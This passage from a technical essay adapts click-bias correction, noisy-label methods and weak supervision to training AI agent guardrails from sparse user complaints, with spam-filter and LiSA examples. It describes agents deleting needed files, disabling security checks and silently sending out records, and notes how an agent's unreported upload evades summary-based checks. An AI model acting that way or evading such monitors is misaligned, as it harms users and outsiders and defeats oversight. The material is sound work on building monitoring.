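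Other students got the whole page of results in reverse order. They looked further down, but judges ranked the results they clicked on lower, on average, than those the remaining students chose. A click therefore meant something like "the best I have seen so far", and its value depended on the other results.

Comparisons between results were more reliable than raw clicks. If a student skipped the second result and clicked on the third, the researchers counted the third as better than the second. The judges agreed with 80.8% of these comparisons, close to the 89.5% agreement between two judges. The rule worked about as well when the researchers swapped or reversed the order of the results. It avoids most of the bias because the student has probably seen both results and chose the lower one despite any trust in the order.

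Some comparisons are less robust. The rule that a clicked result beats the one just below it matched the judges 84.1% of the time in the first experiment, but it would have scored 62.4% even if users had blindly clicked the top result every time. In the second experiment, its accuracy was only 67% with the top two results swapped and 70% with the results in reverse order. A later version of the study, *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2007), found a better source of comparisons in repeated searches. If someone clicked on nothing, reworded the search and then clicked on a result, that result beat the top two from the failed search about 84% of the time.

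An agent's user makes a similar comparison when they correct it and say what it should have done. The user who wrote "Restore those and delete my local copies" had considered two deletions and preferred one. But that preference doesn't show whether either deletion was dangerous, and a guardrail has to allow or block each call separately. Corrections also always go against the agent's choice. Search has a similar problem. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016) point out in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* that comparisons with skipped results can only contradict the existing order, so a system that learns from them tends to reverse the ranking.

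### A click needs two things to happen

The 2016 paper starts from a simple account of clicking, the examination model. A user clicks on a result only if they examine it and judge it relevant:

probability of a click = probability that the user examines the result × probability that the result is relevant

In the basic version, the chance that a user examines a result depends only on the result's position on the page. This is called position bias. The model leaves out trust bias, which changes how users judge results they have already examined, but researchers can add it.

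Recommender systems have a related problem called exposure bias, because people can react only to items the system has shown them. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization with IPS-Weighted BPR and Self-Normalized Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2025) notes that ordinary training on such data implicitly assumes that every user saw every item. If no user saw a film in the listings, such training treats it as unwanted.

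### Weighting each click by how unlikely it was

Suppose a result is relevant to 200 of the 1,000 people who search for something, but it appears in tenth place, where only one person in ten looks. About 20 people will click on it. If each click counts as ten, the total comes back to 200.

This method is called inverse propensity weighting. Each click gets a weight of 1/p, where p, the propensity, is the probability of observing the user's judgement. Here, that is the probability that the user examines the result. A relevant result adds 1/p to the total if the user examines and clicks it, which happens with probability p, and nothing otherwise. Its average contribution is therefore p × 1/p = 1, whatever its position. Irrelevant results add nothing, provided that nobody clicks on them by mistake. The calculation uses only the clicks, so nobody has to interpret missing ones.

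In simulations, Joachims and colleagues compared a system that used these weights with one that used clicks without weighting them. More data hardly helped the unweighted system, because the extra clicks had the same bias. The weighted system kept improving until it came close to one trained on complete expert labels, even though about a third of the simulated clicks were mistakes. Like randomly flipped labels, these mistakes were equally common at every position, so on average they did not change which ranking was best.

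Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, applied the same idea to ratings. People mostly rate things they expect to like, so a system that learns from their ratings gets little data on what they dislike. The researchers weighted each rating by one divided by the probability that the user would provide it.

### Finding the probabilities by experiment

The method needs the propensities, and a search engine can measure them by changing what it shows. Joachims and colleagues did this for seven days on a live search engine for scientific articles, swapping the top result with one from a random position among the first 21. The top result was just as relevant in its new position, so any fall in its click rate had to come from fewer people examining it. For example, if it got 30 clicks per 100 searches in first place and six in tenth, people examined tenth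 place a fifth as often as first.

These swaps reveal only the ratios between the propensities at different positions, but that is enough to choose between rankings. If the true propensities were all half as large, every weight would double and the best ranking would stay the same.

The researchers then trained the weighted system on 21 days of clicks. To test it, they mixed its suggestions with another system's and counted which ones users clicked. Leaving out ties, the weighted system beat the engine's hand-tuned ranking in 87 searches and lost in 48. It beat an unweighted system trained on the same clicks in 95 searches and lost in 60.

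A small random sample can also be enough to estimate the propensities. Schnabel and colleagues had more than 300,000 ratings of songs that Yahoo users had chosen for themselves, and about 54,000 ratings of songs picked at random. They used 5% of the random ratings to estimate how much more likely people are to rate songs they like. With weights based on these estimates, their predictions had a mean squared error of 0.99 on the remaining random ratings, compared with 1.89 without weights. The gain was smaller in a test where 290 people chose coats from an online shop, with the error falling from 1.20 to 1.09. In that test, the researchers estimated the propensities without a random sample.

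### What happened on Baidu's logs

Most of the evidence for these methods came from simulated clicks until Zou and colleagues released a set of real logs from Baidu, the Chinese search engine. The logs cover more than 1.2 billion search sessions from April 2022, and the release also includes expert ratings of results for about 7,000 queries. In their tests, four standard corrections did no better overall than ignoring the bias.

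Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, suspected that the tests were flawed. Zou and colleagues had taken their estimates of position bias from another toolkit instead of measuring it on Baidu's data, and a random ordering scored higher than all their trained systems. So Hager and colleagues cleaned the data, trained better models and estimated position bias in four ways. The estimates were similar and all showed that users strongly favoured the top of the page.

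The table gives some of their results. The expert score is higher when results that experts rated well appear near the top, and a lower click error means better predictions of what users will click.

| Ranking method | Click error | Expert score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random order | 0.944 | 6.69 |
| Trained on clicks, no correction | 0.221 | 7.55 |
| Same, with position bias as part of the model | 0.213 | 7.64 |
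| Same, with inverse propensity weighting | 0.214 | 7.44 |
| Best system trained on clicks (no correction) | – | 8.48 |
| BM25 (no training on clicks) | – | 9.54 |

Both corrections improved click predictions, but neither clearly improved the ranking by the experts' standard, and inverse propensity weighting made it slightly worse. Some other combinations of method and data brought small gains. BM25, a 1990s formula that scores pages by the words they share with the query, beat every system trained on clicks, including those that used the BM25 score as an input.

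Hager and colleagues could not establish why. Users and experts may want different things from a search. The experts also rated many pages ranked too low for users to have seen, so the click data contained little about such pages. Baidu's existing ranking may have been so good that there was little left to learn from clicks. The tests covered one search engine and corrected only for position, so they do not show that the method fails in general.

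Newer work has not settled the matter. *A Control Function Framework for Mitigating Position Bias in Learning to Rank* (2025) reports good results on benchmarks and industrial data, including where the existing ranking is already strong. In *A Causal Information-Flow Framework for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* (2026), Gong, Ai and colleagues argue that existing methods cannot measure the bias that remains after correction. They add such a measure to training and report better rankings on standard benchmarks.

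A guardrail developer could easily repeat the Baidu experience. Correcting for uneven reporting might make the guardrail better at predicting complaints without making it better at detecting danger. The developer would discover this only by having experts judge the actions directly.

### From clicks to reports of harm

The examination model carries over to complaints with one change of wording:

reporting probability = probability that the user notices the harm × probability that the user reports it once noticed

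The estimated number of harms of a given kind is then the number of confirmed reports divided by the reporting probability. Here is an invented example with three kinds of harm:

| What the agent did | Noticed | Reported once noticed | Reporting probability | Reports | Estimated harms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Deleted a file the user needed that day | 80% | 50% | 0.40 | 8 | 20 |
| Switched off a security check | 10% | 50% | 0.05 | 2 | 40 |
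| Sent other people's records to an outside service | 0% | – | 0 | 0 | No estimate |

Users report deleted files four times as often as disabled security checks, but after the correction, disabled checks are twice as common. The two factors also call for different remedies. A clearer account of what the agent did would help users notice more problems, while an easier way to complain would help them report the ones they notice.

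The correction would also have fixed the error in the invented week, where uneven reporting made a looser guardrail look better than a stricter one. Dividing the 2 reported false allows by their 10% reporting rate gives the true figure of 20, and dividing the 100 reported false blocks by their 25% reporting rate gives the true figure of 400.

An expert should check that each complaint is genuine before the developer gives it a large weight. Users complained about 52 allowed calls that week, but only two were dangerous. Dividing all 52 by 10% would give an estimate of 520 false allows. Mistaken clicks are less of a problem in search because they are spread fairly evenly, whereas mistaken complaints probably cluster around particular kinds of action, such as changes to a page's design.

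Counting harms this way requires only the reports, but training a guardrail also requires examples of safe actions, and users' silence does not reliably identify them. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* describes learning from ambiguous silence as an open problem when users are also more likely to react to some answers than to others. Methods that handle ambiguous silence often assume unbiased data, while methods that correct for uneven reactions need explicit labels.

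### When the probability is zero

The third row of the table has no estimate because zero divided by zero is undefined. If no user can notice that the agent has sent away other people's records, the log will contain no reports of it, whether it happened twice or 10,000 times.

Inverse propensity weighting works only if every case that matters has some chance of appearing in the data, a condition statisticians call positivity. Joachims and colleagues require it for every relevant result, and Schnabel and colleagues require it for every pair of user and item. Search engines can usually meet it, since somebody will eventually scroll to the bottom of the page. Many silent harms do not meet it, such as those that fall on people who never use the agent. Adding more users or more months of logs does not help if a harm has no chance of appearing in any of them.

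A broad category can hide the failure. Suppose the developer groups all privacy leaks together. In one month, 20 leaks expose users' own data and 20 expose other people's. Users report 10% of the first kind and none of the second. The log then has two reports, and dividing by the average reporting probability of 5% gives the correct total of 40. But both reports concern users' own data, so a guardrail trained on them with extra weight would get no examples of the other leaks. If leaks of other people's data tripled the next month, the estimate would stay at 40 while the true number rose to 80.

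### One report that stands for twenty

Even when the probability is above zero, a small one makes the estimate unstable. Each report of a disabled security check counts as 20 harms, so the estimate can only be 0, 20, 40, 60 and so on. If there really were 40 such harms and users reported each one independently with a probability of 5%, there would be a 13% chance of no reports at all. There would be a 14% chance of four or more, which would put the estimate at 80 or higher. The standard deviation is

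√(N × (1 − p) ÷ p)

where N is the true number of harms. This gives about 28 for the 40 disabled checks, but only about 5 for the 20 deleted files. Collecting reports for longer reduces the relative error, but the agent, its users and the guardrail may all change in the meantime, and the reporting probability with them.

Search researchers limit the problem by clipping, which raises any propensity below a chosen minimum to that minimum. This caps the weights and makes the estimate steadier, but adds some bias. Joachims and colleagues found in simulations that clipping helped when data was scarce. They also found that setting small propensities too high did little damage, while setting them too low could do a lot.

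Clipping is more dangerous for a guardrail than for a search engine. Hager and colleagues used a minimum of 0.1 in their Baidu tests, and the lowest propensity on the search engine for scientific articles was about 0.12. Reporting probabilities for harms can be much lower. A minimum of 0.1 would cut the estimate for disabled security checks from 40 to 20, and it would cut the estimate by nine tenths for a harm that users report once in 100 times. Clipping would take the most weight from the harms that users notice least, which the correction was meant to recover.

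### Why the probabilities are hard to learn

Even in recommendation, where data is plentiful, *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025) describes setting the propensities as a major challenge. Two reports of a disabled security check are equally consistent with 40 harms that each had a 5% chance of being reported and with four that each had a 50% chance.

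Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, proved a similar result for a common type of search model, which predicts clicks by adding a score for the result to a score for its position. If every result always appears in the same place, raising the result's score and lowering the position's by the same amount leaves the prediction unchanged. The model can separate the two scores if the engine shows the same result, or results with similar features, in different places. Even then, wrong assumptions about users' behaviour can distort the scores, and the distortion grows as the ranking becomes less random.

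Although a guardrail team cannot let dangerous actions through at random to learn which ones users report, it can safely vary what users see. Suppose a random half of sessions end with a plain list of everything the agent sent to outside services. If those sessions produce 30 confirmed reports of leaks and the others produce 10, the list has tripled the probability that a user reports a leak. Like the swaps in search, this gives only a ratio, and the true probabilities could be 60% and 20% or 3% and 1%. But because no probability can exceed 100%, users without the list report at most about a third of these leaks.

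Other methods give absolute figures but apply to few cases. In Anthropic's test with planted commands, testers denied 13.6% of clearly dangerous requests, but that figure is little help in estimating harms that users discover later. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022) uses repeat reports of the same incident to estimate how readily city residents report problems such as potholes and fallen trees. If most reported potholes soon get a second and third report, few potholes are likely to go unreported. The method requires that several people could come across the same problem independently. That is true when an agent breaks a shared website, but in most sessions only one person could notice the problem.

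The team could also have experts review a random sample of calls and check which of the harms they find had drawn a complaint, much as Schnabel and colleagues used randomly chosen songs. But in the invented week, the experts would have to read all 99,520 allowed calls to find all 20 false allows. Two of the 20 had drawn complaints, which is compatible with a reporting probability from about 1% to 32%.

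Using a single reporting probability for all users may also be wrong. In *Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank*, Niu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier search research for assuming an "average" user, and calculate weights that account for who is searching. The difference could be large for agents, because fluent users complain much more than beginners. Suppose fluent users report half their harms and beginners report one in 100. If fluent users suffer ten harms and beginners suffer 100, the log will have about five reports from fluent users and one from beginners. Dividing each group's reports by its own probability gives 110 harms. Dividing all six reports by the average of the two probabilities, 25.5%, gives about 24.

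Some decisions need only a rough estimate of the reporting probability. In the invented week, the stricter setting would halve the false allows but add 200 false blocks, and the organisation counts each false allow as 40 false blocks. If users report false allows with probability p, two confirmed reports imply about 2/p false allows. Preventing half of them is worth 40/p false blocks, which exceeds the 200 added whenever p is below 20%, so the developer does not need to know that the true figure is 10%. If a clearer display of the agent's actions raised confirmed reports of false allows more than fivefold, the original probability must have been below 20%, since the new one cannot exceed 100%, and the stricter setting would be justified.

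## Turning user signals into training labels

The quickest way to turn a log into training data is to label every call that drew a complaint as dangerous and every other call as safe. In the invented week, this rule would mislabel 50 of the 52 allowed calls that drew complaints, as well as 18 dangerous calls that drew none.

An expert could correct the first 50 labels by reading the complaints, but correcting the other 18 would mean reading nearly all of the 99,468 allowed calls that drew no complaint. Three machine learning methods avoid this search, and each depends on an assumption about how the errors arise.

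### Correcting for known error rates

In *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013), Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues assume that labels flip at random, but at a different rate for each class. A complaint log has two such rates. The miss rate, m, is the share of dangerous calls that draw no complaint, here 18 out of 20, or 90%. The false complaint rate, f, is the share of safe calls that draw one, here 50 out of 99,500, or about 0.05%.

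Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a number that measures how far its predictions are from the labels. Suppose that the loss for one prediction would be D if the call were dangerous and S if it were safe. The developer doesn't know which applies, so the method replaces both with corrected versions:

loss after a complaint = [(1 − f) × D − m × S] ÷ (1 − m − f)

loss after silence = [(1 − m) × S − f × D] ÷ (1 − m − f)

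With the rates from the invented week, the corrected loss is about 10 × D − 9 × S for a complaint, and about S minus a tiny fraction of D for silence. Any single corrected loss can be far from the true loss, but the errors cancel out on average. The corrected loss averages exactly D for a dangerous call, which draws a complaint one time in ten, and exactly S for a safe call.

The same weights can be used to estimate how many allowed calls were dangerous. The 52 complaints add 522 to the count and the 99,468 silent calls subtract 502, which gives the correct total of 20. But because the estimate is a small difference between two large numbers, it is very sensitive to the assumed false complaint rate. If the developer assumed a rate of 0.04%, the estimate would be 122 dangerous calls, and at 0.06% it would be minus 78.

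Natarajan and colleagues require the two rates to add up to less than 1, and their guarantee weakens as the sum approaches 1. Here the sum is already 0.9005. The method fails completely for blocked calls, because users protested 25% of the false blocks and 25% of the correct ones. The share of false blocks without a protest (75%) and the share of correct blocks with one (25%) therefore add up to exactly 1, and the formula divides by zero.

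A second version of the method changes the threshold instead of the loss. A type of action that is dangerous half the time would draw a complaint only about 5% of the time, so a model that predicts complaints should flag an action once the predicted chance of a complaint passes 5%, not 50%. An organisation that considers one false allow as bad as 40 false blocks would want to block any action with more than a 1 in 41 chance of being dangerous, which corresponds to a complaint chance of about 0.3%.

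Natarajan and colleagues corrupted 40% of the labels in an artificial dataset, at random within each class, and the corrected methods still classified more than 88% of cases correctly. The researchers knew the error rates because they had injected the errors themselves. A developer has to estimate these rates, which *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) calls the bottleneck in practice because it requires extra assumptions, some clean labels or several noisy labels for the same case. In an agent log, the false complaint rate is easy to estimate by reviewing the complaints. The miss rate is much harder to estimate because it depends on the dangerous calls that nobody reported.

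### When silence means unknown

If an expert reviews the complaints and discards the 50 mistaken ones, the false complaint rate falls to zero. The log then contains a few calls that are certainly dangerous and many that could be dangerous or safe. *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018), a survey of methods for such data, explains that a case without a label is either truly negative or a positive that the labelling process did not select.

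*Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Elkan and Noto, 2008) describes this problem in a database of proteins involved in signalling across cell membranes. The database listed thousands of proteins that belonged in it, but there was no matching list of proteins known not to belong. A biologist asked for counterexamples could only answer "all other proteins", some of which also belonged in the database.

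Their solution has two steps. The developer first trains an ordinary model to predict which calls will have a confirmed complaint, then divides its prediction by a constant:

probability of danger = probability of a confirmed complaint ÷ c

Here c is the reporting probability, which the method assumes is the same for every dangerous call. Suppose an agent deletes remote branches 1,000 times, and experts confirm 20 complaints about these deletions. If c is 10%, 200 of the deletions were dangerous. Twenty of those are labeled, so the other 180 are among the 980 unlabeled deletions, and each unlabeled deletion has about an 18% chance of being dangerous. The developer can enter each one in the training data twice, as a dangerous example with a weight of 0.18 and as a safe example with a weight of 0.82.

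Elkan and Noto also found a way to estimate c without any negative examples. A call that is certain to be dangerous has a chance c of a confirmed complaint, so they average the model's predictions over confirmed cases it did not train on. On artificial data in which 20% of the positive cases had labels, they used 20 such cases and estimated c at 19.3%. On the protein records, where they had already found by hand the 348 positives among 4,906 unlabelled records, their methods did better than the best earlier one.

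This estimate of c relies on the model recognising dangerous calls with certainty. The text of a tool call is often not enough for that, because the same upload can be routine or a leak. If the confirmed complaints concern calls whose text indicates only a 50% chance of danger, the estimate of c will be half the true value, and every estimated risk will double.

Assuming that users report all harms with equal probability is even less realistic. Suppose users report 40% of harmful file deletions and none of the leaks of other people's data. All the confirmed complaints then concern deletions, so c is estimated at about 40%. The model learns that leaks never lead to complaints and predicts a complaint probability of zero for them. Dividing that by 40% still gives zero, so the model rates every leak as safe.

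*Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018) argues that most real data of this kind has some such bias, because people label the positive cases that are easiest to find or most obvious. The paper builds the labelling process into training, in effect weighting by reporting probability, and reports better classifiers even when the labelling process was unknown. *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* argues that existing corrections either need a separate reporting probability for each case or assume too much about the process, and proposes a less restrictive assumption. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) applies positive-unlabeled learning to agents' safety alarms.

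Confirmed false allows are also scarce. The invented week has two, which at that rate is about 100 a year across all kinds of danger. Kim and colleagues consider repeated retraining poorly suited to such sparse reports, and instead store what they learn from them as reusable rules. A developer who wants to train a classifier needs other sources of labels.

### Five rules for an agent log

*Data Programming* (Ratner, De Sa and colleagues, 2016) proposed that experts write short programs, called labelling functions, instead of labelling cases by hand. Each function labels the cases it applies to and abstains on the rest. The functions may be wrong and contradict each other, so a statistical model estimates how reliable each one is and combines their outputs into a probability for each case.

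Here are five such rules for an agent log. Only the first depends on the user's reaction.

| Rule | Label | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A user's correction identifies a call that went beyond what they had asked for or permitted | Dangerous | Harms the user did not notice |
| Someone reverts the agent's commit within 30 days and gives lost data or security as the reason | Dangerous | Emails, payments and anything else outside version control |
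| A security scan finds a new weakness in lines that the call changed | Dangerous | Weaknesses with no known pattern, and harms outside the code |
| An incident ticket opened within 90 days names a file, account or service that the call changed | Dangerous | Harms that nobody in the organisation discovers |
| The call only read files inside the project and sent nothing out | Safe | A password that the agent read here and sent out in a later call |

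Every rule abstains when its condition does not hold, so no tool call is labeled safe merely because a signal is missing. The second rule requires a reason for the revert because developers also revert commits that are merely buggy or unwanted. A commit may contain the work of dozens of tool calls, so the rule should label only the calls that wrote the offending lines.

*SafetyDrift* (2026) used rules like the fifth to label 2,947 steps from simulated agent runs. Fixed rules based on the tool and the sensitivity of the file labeled 85% of the steps, and a language model labeled the rest. The rules could not account for the content of an action, such as whether the agent had removed private details from an email, and they sometimes rated harmless commands as too risky.

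To see how the labels combine, suppose one call in 1,000 is dangerous. The scan flags 30% of dangerous calls and 0.5% of safe ones, so a finding multiplies the odds of danger by 60 and raises the probability to about 6%. If users correct 10% of dangerous calls and 0.05% of safe ones, a correction multiplies the odds by a further 200. A call with both a finding and a correction then has a 92% chance of being dangerous, if the two rules make mistakes independently. The developer trains the guardrail on that probability, counting the call as 92% dangerous and 8% safe.

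Those rates are invented, and the difficulty is to find the real ones without correct labels. Ratner and colleagues estimate them from how often the rules agree. Suppose three rules label every case, the two classes are equally common, and the rules are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, the first and second will agree on 74% of cases, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. The developer sees only these three percentages but can work backwards. Doubling each and subtracting 1 gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. For the first rule,

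(2 × accuracy − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 ÷ 0.24 = 0.64

which gives an accuracy of 90%. The actual method fits all the rates at once and allows for abstentions, but it draws on the same information.

Agent logs are harder to work with. When only one call in 1,000 is dangerous, a rule that labels everything safe is right 99.9% of the time, and two such rules always agree. The developer therefore has to model errors on dangerous and safe calls separately. The rules also need to label some of the same items. In one test by Ratner and colleagues on gene interactions, only 0.35% of the items had labels from more than one rule, but that was still about 6,000 items. A log with 52 complaints may contain no call with both a complaint and an incident ticket.

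In tests on extracting facts from news articles and two kinds of scientific literature, the method raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by a modest average of 2.34 points over a script that ran the same rules in a fixed order and took the first answer. With hand-tuned features, the improved system for news articles still found only 29% of the target facts. The saving in labour was more impressive. At a one-day event, a handful of bioinformatics researchers wrote rules that brought a disease-tagging model within 10 points of one trained on hand labels.

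### Rules with the same blind spot

Estimating accuracy from agreement gives wrong results when the rules make the same mistakes. If three rules always give the same answer, they agree 100% of the time, and the formula estimates each rule's accuracy at 100%, however often they are wrong.

A developer can create this problem by accident. Suppose the company's software opens an incident ticket for every scan finding. The third and fourth rules then flag the same calls for the same reason. A model that treats the two rules as independent multiplies the odds by 60 twice and estimates a 78% probability of danger. The true probability is still about 6%, because the ticket adds no information.

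Errors of omission are worse because they leave nothing to investigate. Suppose a developer adds three rules that label calls as safe: one when the user accepts the work, another when the agent's final summary mentions no problem, and a third when a language model reads that summary and approves it. Each rule wrongly passes half of the dangerous calls. All three depend on what the agent reported, so an agent that uploads a customer list without mentioning it gets past all three. If the rules' mistakes were independent, about 12 in 100 dangerous calls would pass all three, but if the rules pass the same half, 50 in 100 do.

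*Learning the Structure of Generative Models without Labeled Data* (2017) reports that developers had serious problems with unnoticed correlations between labelling rules. To demonstrate this, the researchers added copies of a rule that labelled cases at random. A model that assumes the rules are independent can give the copies more total weight than the real rules. When the researchers had the model learn which rules depended on each other, it identified the copies and stopped counting them as separate evidence.

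Rühling Cachay, Boecking and Dubrawski (2021) found in *Dependency Structure Misspecification in Multi-Source Weak Supervision Models* that modelling the dependencies between rules can make the results substantially worse, even when those dependencies look sensible. According to *Reliable Programmatic Weak Supervision with Confidence Intervals for Label Probabilities* (2025), most methods assume a specific statistical model of the rules. The paper presents a method that calculates a range for each label's probability instead of a single figure. A developer could train only on the calls whose whole range is close to 0 or 1.

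None of this helps when every rule misses a harm. The best protection is to choose sources that record different things. A record of what left the company's network would show that the customer list had been sent out, even if neither the user nor the agent mentioned it.

### What happened with spam filters

Email providers have trained spam filters on user reports for many years. As with guardrails, most users never report anything, and the filter can err by letting through bad messages or blocking good ones. Spam is easier to study, however, because it is common and a reader can usually recognise it from the message alone.

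Sculley and Cormack (2008), in *Filtering Email Spam in the Presence of Noisy User Feedback*, tested leading spam filters that had been nearly perfect when trained on accurate labels. When trained on noisy labels, some performed worse and others failed. Sculley and Cormack then modified the filters to tolerate label errors. This worked when the errors were uniformly random, but errors made by real people remained a difficult problem.

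The human labels came from a website, SpamOrHam. Visitors saw emails drawn at random from a public collection of 92,189 and clicked "spam", "ham" (legitimate mail) or "I'm not sure", according to the security publication Virus Bulletin (2006). The organisers of a research competition had already labelled the same collection carefully, so Sculley and Cormack could compare the two sets of labels.

Cormack and Kołcz (2009) report in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth* that the human errors did more damage than the artificial ones. One filter that handled artificial errors well did poorly with human ones, and none of the repairs came close to the performance of training on clean labels. The volunteers were wrong about 6.7% of the time, while the best filters, given clean labels, were wrong less than 0.5% of the time.

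The volunteers also tended to make the same mistakes. Cormack and Kołcz took two labels from the website for each of 80,476 messages, and each set was wrong on about 7% of them. Both labels were wrong on 1,467 messages, compared with about 460 if the mistakes had been independent within spam and within legitimate mail. A second opinion from a similar person therefore helps less than an independent one would, just as a second rule helps less when both rules miss the same cases.

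The experiment was easier than learning from an agent log in one respect. The volunteers labeled every message they saw, so although they made mistakes, nobody had to guess what a missing label meant. Cormack and Kołcz suspect that treating unreported mail as legitimate produces even more errors. However, the volunteers were judging other people's mail, and the recipients might have made fewer mistakes.

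Some apparent errors are disagreements between users. *Personalized Spam Filtering for Gray Mail* (2008) examines messages that one person could reasonably call spam and another would want. Any filter that gives everyone the same answer does badly on these. A filter with a simple model of each user's preferences caught as much as 40% more spam. A guardrail could likewise learn that one team lets agents push code without asking and another does not. But it should limit how far it follows preferences about actions that affect outsiders, because a recruiter who is happy to share applicants' files, for example, cannot consent for the applicants.

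### Errors that depend on the case

*Genre-based decomposition of email class noise* offers an explanation for the trouble with human labels. Labeling errors are seldom uniform in practice, and people's mistakes about email depend heavily on the content. The study also found that people tend to mislabel the cases where a classifier's confident prediction contradicts the human label, so a developer could send those cases back for review. Deleting them automatically would be dangerous for a guardrail. In the invented week, the guardrail classified the two confirmed false allows as safe, so an automatic cleaner that relied on its predictions might delete both.

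Researchers call this instance-dependent noise, where the chance of a wrong label varies from case to case even within a class. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives the example of a blurry X-ray, which a doctor is more likely to misread than a clear one. The paper keeps the condition from loss correction, that the two error rates must add up to less than 1, but requires it for every case rather than only on average. Users never report the leak of applicants' files, so the miss rate alone is 1 for that case and the condition fails, however well users report other harms.

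A developer also cannot learn a separate error rate for each case from the noisy labels alone. *MIND* (2026) explains that these rates cannot be determined without further constraints, since a danger that users rarely report can produce the same labels as a danger that rarely occurs. It assumes that errors come in a limited number of types, each with fixed rates, and that the model can learn to recognise cases that clearly belong to one type. In an agent log, the types might be harms that users see at once, harms they discover later and harms they never see, though the last type would still produce no reports to learn from.

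Such methods are hard to test because researchers seldom know why a particular label is wrong. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) avoids this problem by damaging the inputs in known ways, for instance by adding specks that gradually fill the gaps in an image of a digit. Researchers could run a similar test on agent logs by hiding chosen details of a tool call from reviewers and recording which mistakes the reviewers then make.

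### Reports made in bad faith

Once spammers realised that filters learned from users, they began posing as users to mislead the filters. In *Spam or ham?*, Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011) studied four months of votes at a large webmail provider and found that spammers were using hijacked accounts to mark their own messages as "not spam". Their method identified 1.1 million accounts that may have been compromised. Virus Bulletin (2010) had already reported that Microsoft was suing a spammer over similar votes from fake accounts. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) counted at least four large attempts to mislead Gmail's filter this way between late November 2017 and early 2018.

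These errors are deliberate. The attackers choose which messages to defend, so collecting more reports can make the labels worse. Similarly, someone who wanted a guardrail to permit a certain kind of action could use many accounts to protest whenever it blocked one. Bursztein also describes the opposite, where people use feedback systems to get legitimate content penalised.

He recommends limiting how much of the training data any small group of users can supply, and checking that feedback is authentic before acting on it. *Trusting spam reporters* (2008) proposes giving more weight to people whose past reports proved reliable. For a guardrail, the track record should come from cases that experts have checked. If it came from agreement with other users, a large group of fake accounts could make one another look reliable.

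### Assembling the dataset

In the invented week, an expert who read all 172 objections would produce 172 correct labels. The expert would label 22 calls dangerous, 20 of which the guardrail had already blocked, and 150 calls safe, including 100 false blocks. These labels are a good start, but they cover only calls that users objected to. The other 99,828 calls should stay unlabelled until one of the three methods can assign them a probability. Each method has conditions that the developer should check before using it.

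| Method | What has to be true | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Loss correction | The developer knows both error rates, they are constant within each class, and they add up to well below 1 | Vary the rates within their margin of error and see whether the estimated number of dangerous calls stays positive and fairly stable |
| Positive-unlabelled learning | Every danger label is correct, and users report all kinds of danger equally often | Have an expert confirm each complaint, then compare the harms in the complaints with those in past incidents that users did not report |
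| Data programming | The model correctly represents which rules err together, and at least one rule can detect each kind of harm | Run the rules on known examples of each kind of harm and count how often each rule misses them, alone and together with others |

The developer should store the dated output of every rule, as well as the final probability. Then, if a ticket about the missing backups arrives four months after the agent deleted them, the developer can recalculate the label for that deletion. The developer can also use this record to withdraw a rule's labels if the rule turns out to duplicate another, or a user's reports if the account turns out to be fake.

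## Updating the guardrail from sparse reports

Suppose an agent emails a client's contract to an outside address, the user reports it, and an expert confirms that the guardrail should have blocked the email. The developer now has one reliable label and four main ways to use it, which differ in how many future decisions a single report can change.

Retraining adjusts the weights of the guardrail's model. It can pick up patterns that nobody has put into words, but one new example hardly affects a model trained on thousands. Repeating the example until it has an effect may teach the model something irrelevant, such as the client's name. Moving the threshold takes much less data because it changes only one number. If the guardrail blocks actions with a danger score of 0.5 or more and gave this email 0.3, lowering the threshold to 0.3 would block the email, but it would also block every safe action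 that scores between 0.3 and 0.5, including ones that have nothing to do with email.

A written rule can be limited to a narrow category, such as emails with contracts attached, and anyone can read or delete it, but someone has to decide which actions it covers. The developer can avoid that decision by storing the reported case and showing it to the guardrail's model when a similar action comes up. This helps only if the search matches the new action to the stored case.

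When reports are few, an advantage of rules and stored cases is that the developer can withdraw one without affecting the rest. Retraining becomes practical if the developer can turn a few reports into many examples. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this at Sangfor, a Chinese technology company. For each new kind of failure, staff confirm the problem and supply at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 more, half harmful and half harmless. The system retrains a small model on everything it has kept so far, and releases the new version only if it handles the new threat well and has not become much worse at handling earlier ones.

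Each round takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work. The system dealt with 14 of the 15 new threats that came up between April and June 2026. For one of them, requests for help with gambling, the share of harmful messages caught rose from 43% to 99%. But this guardrail screens conversations, not tool calls, and few agent developers will have 30 examples of one problem. At two confirmed false allows a week, as in the invented week, collecting 30 would take 15 weeks even if they were all of the same kind.

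### How LiSA turns reports into rules

LiSA, Kim and colleagues' method for sparse reports, combines written rules with retrieval and leaves the guardrail's model unchanged. At the end of each day, a stronger language model reads the reported mistakes and writes at most three general rules, called broad policies. One policy from the experiments allows people in confidential roles to share public information, such as event schedules, as long as they disclose nothing protected. The software merges policies that mean nearly the same thing and adds together the evidence for them. When a new case arrives, it searches for relevant policies and adds at most two to the guardrail's prompt.

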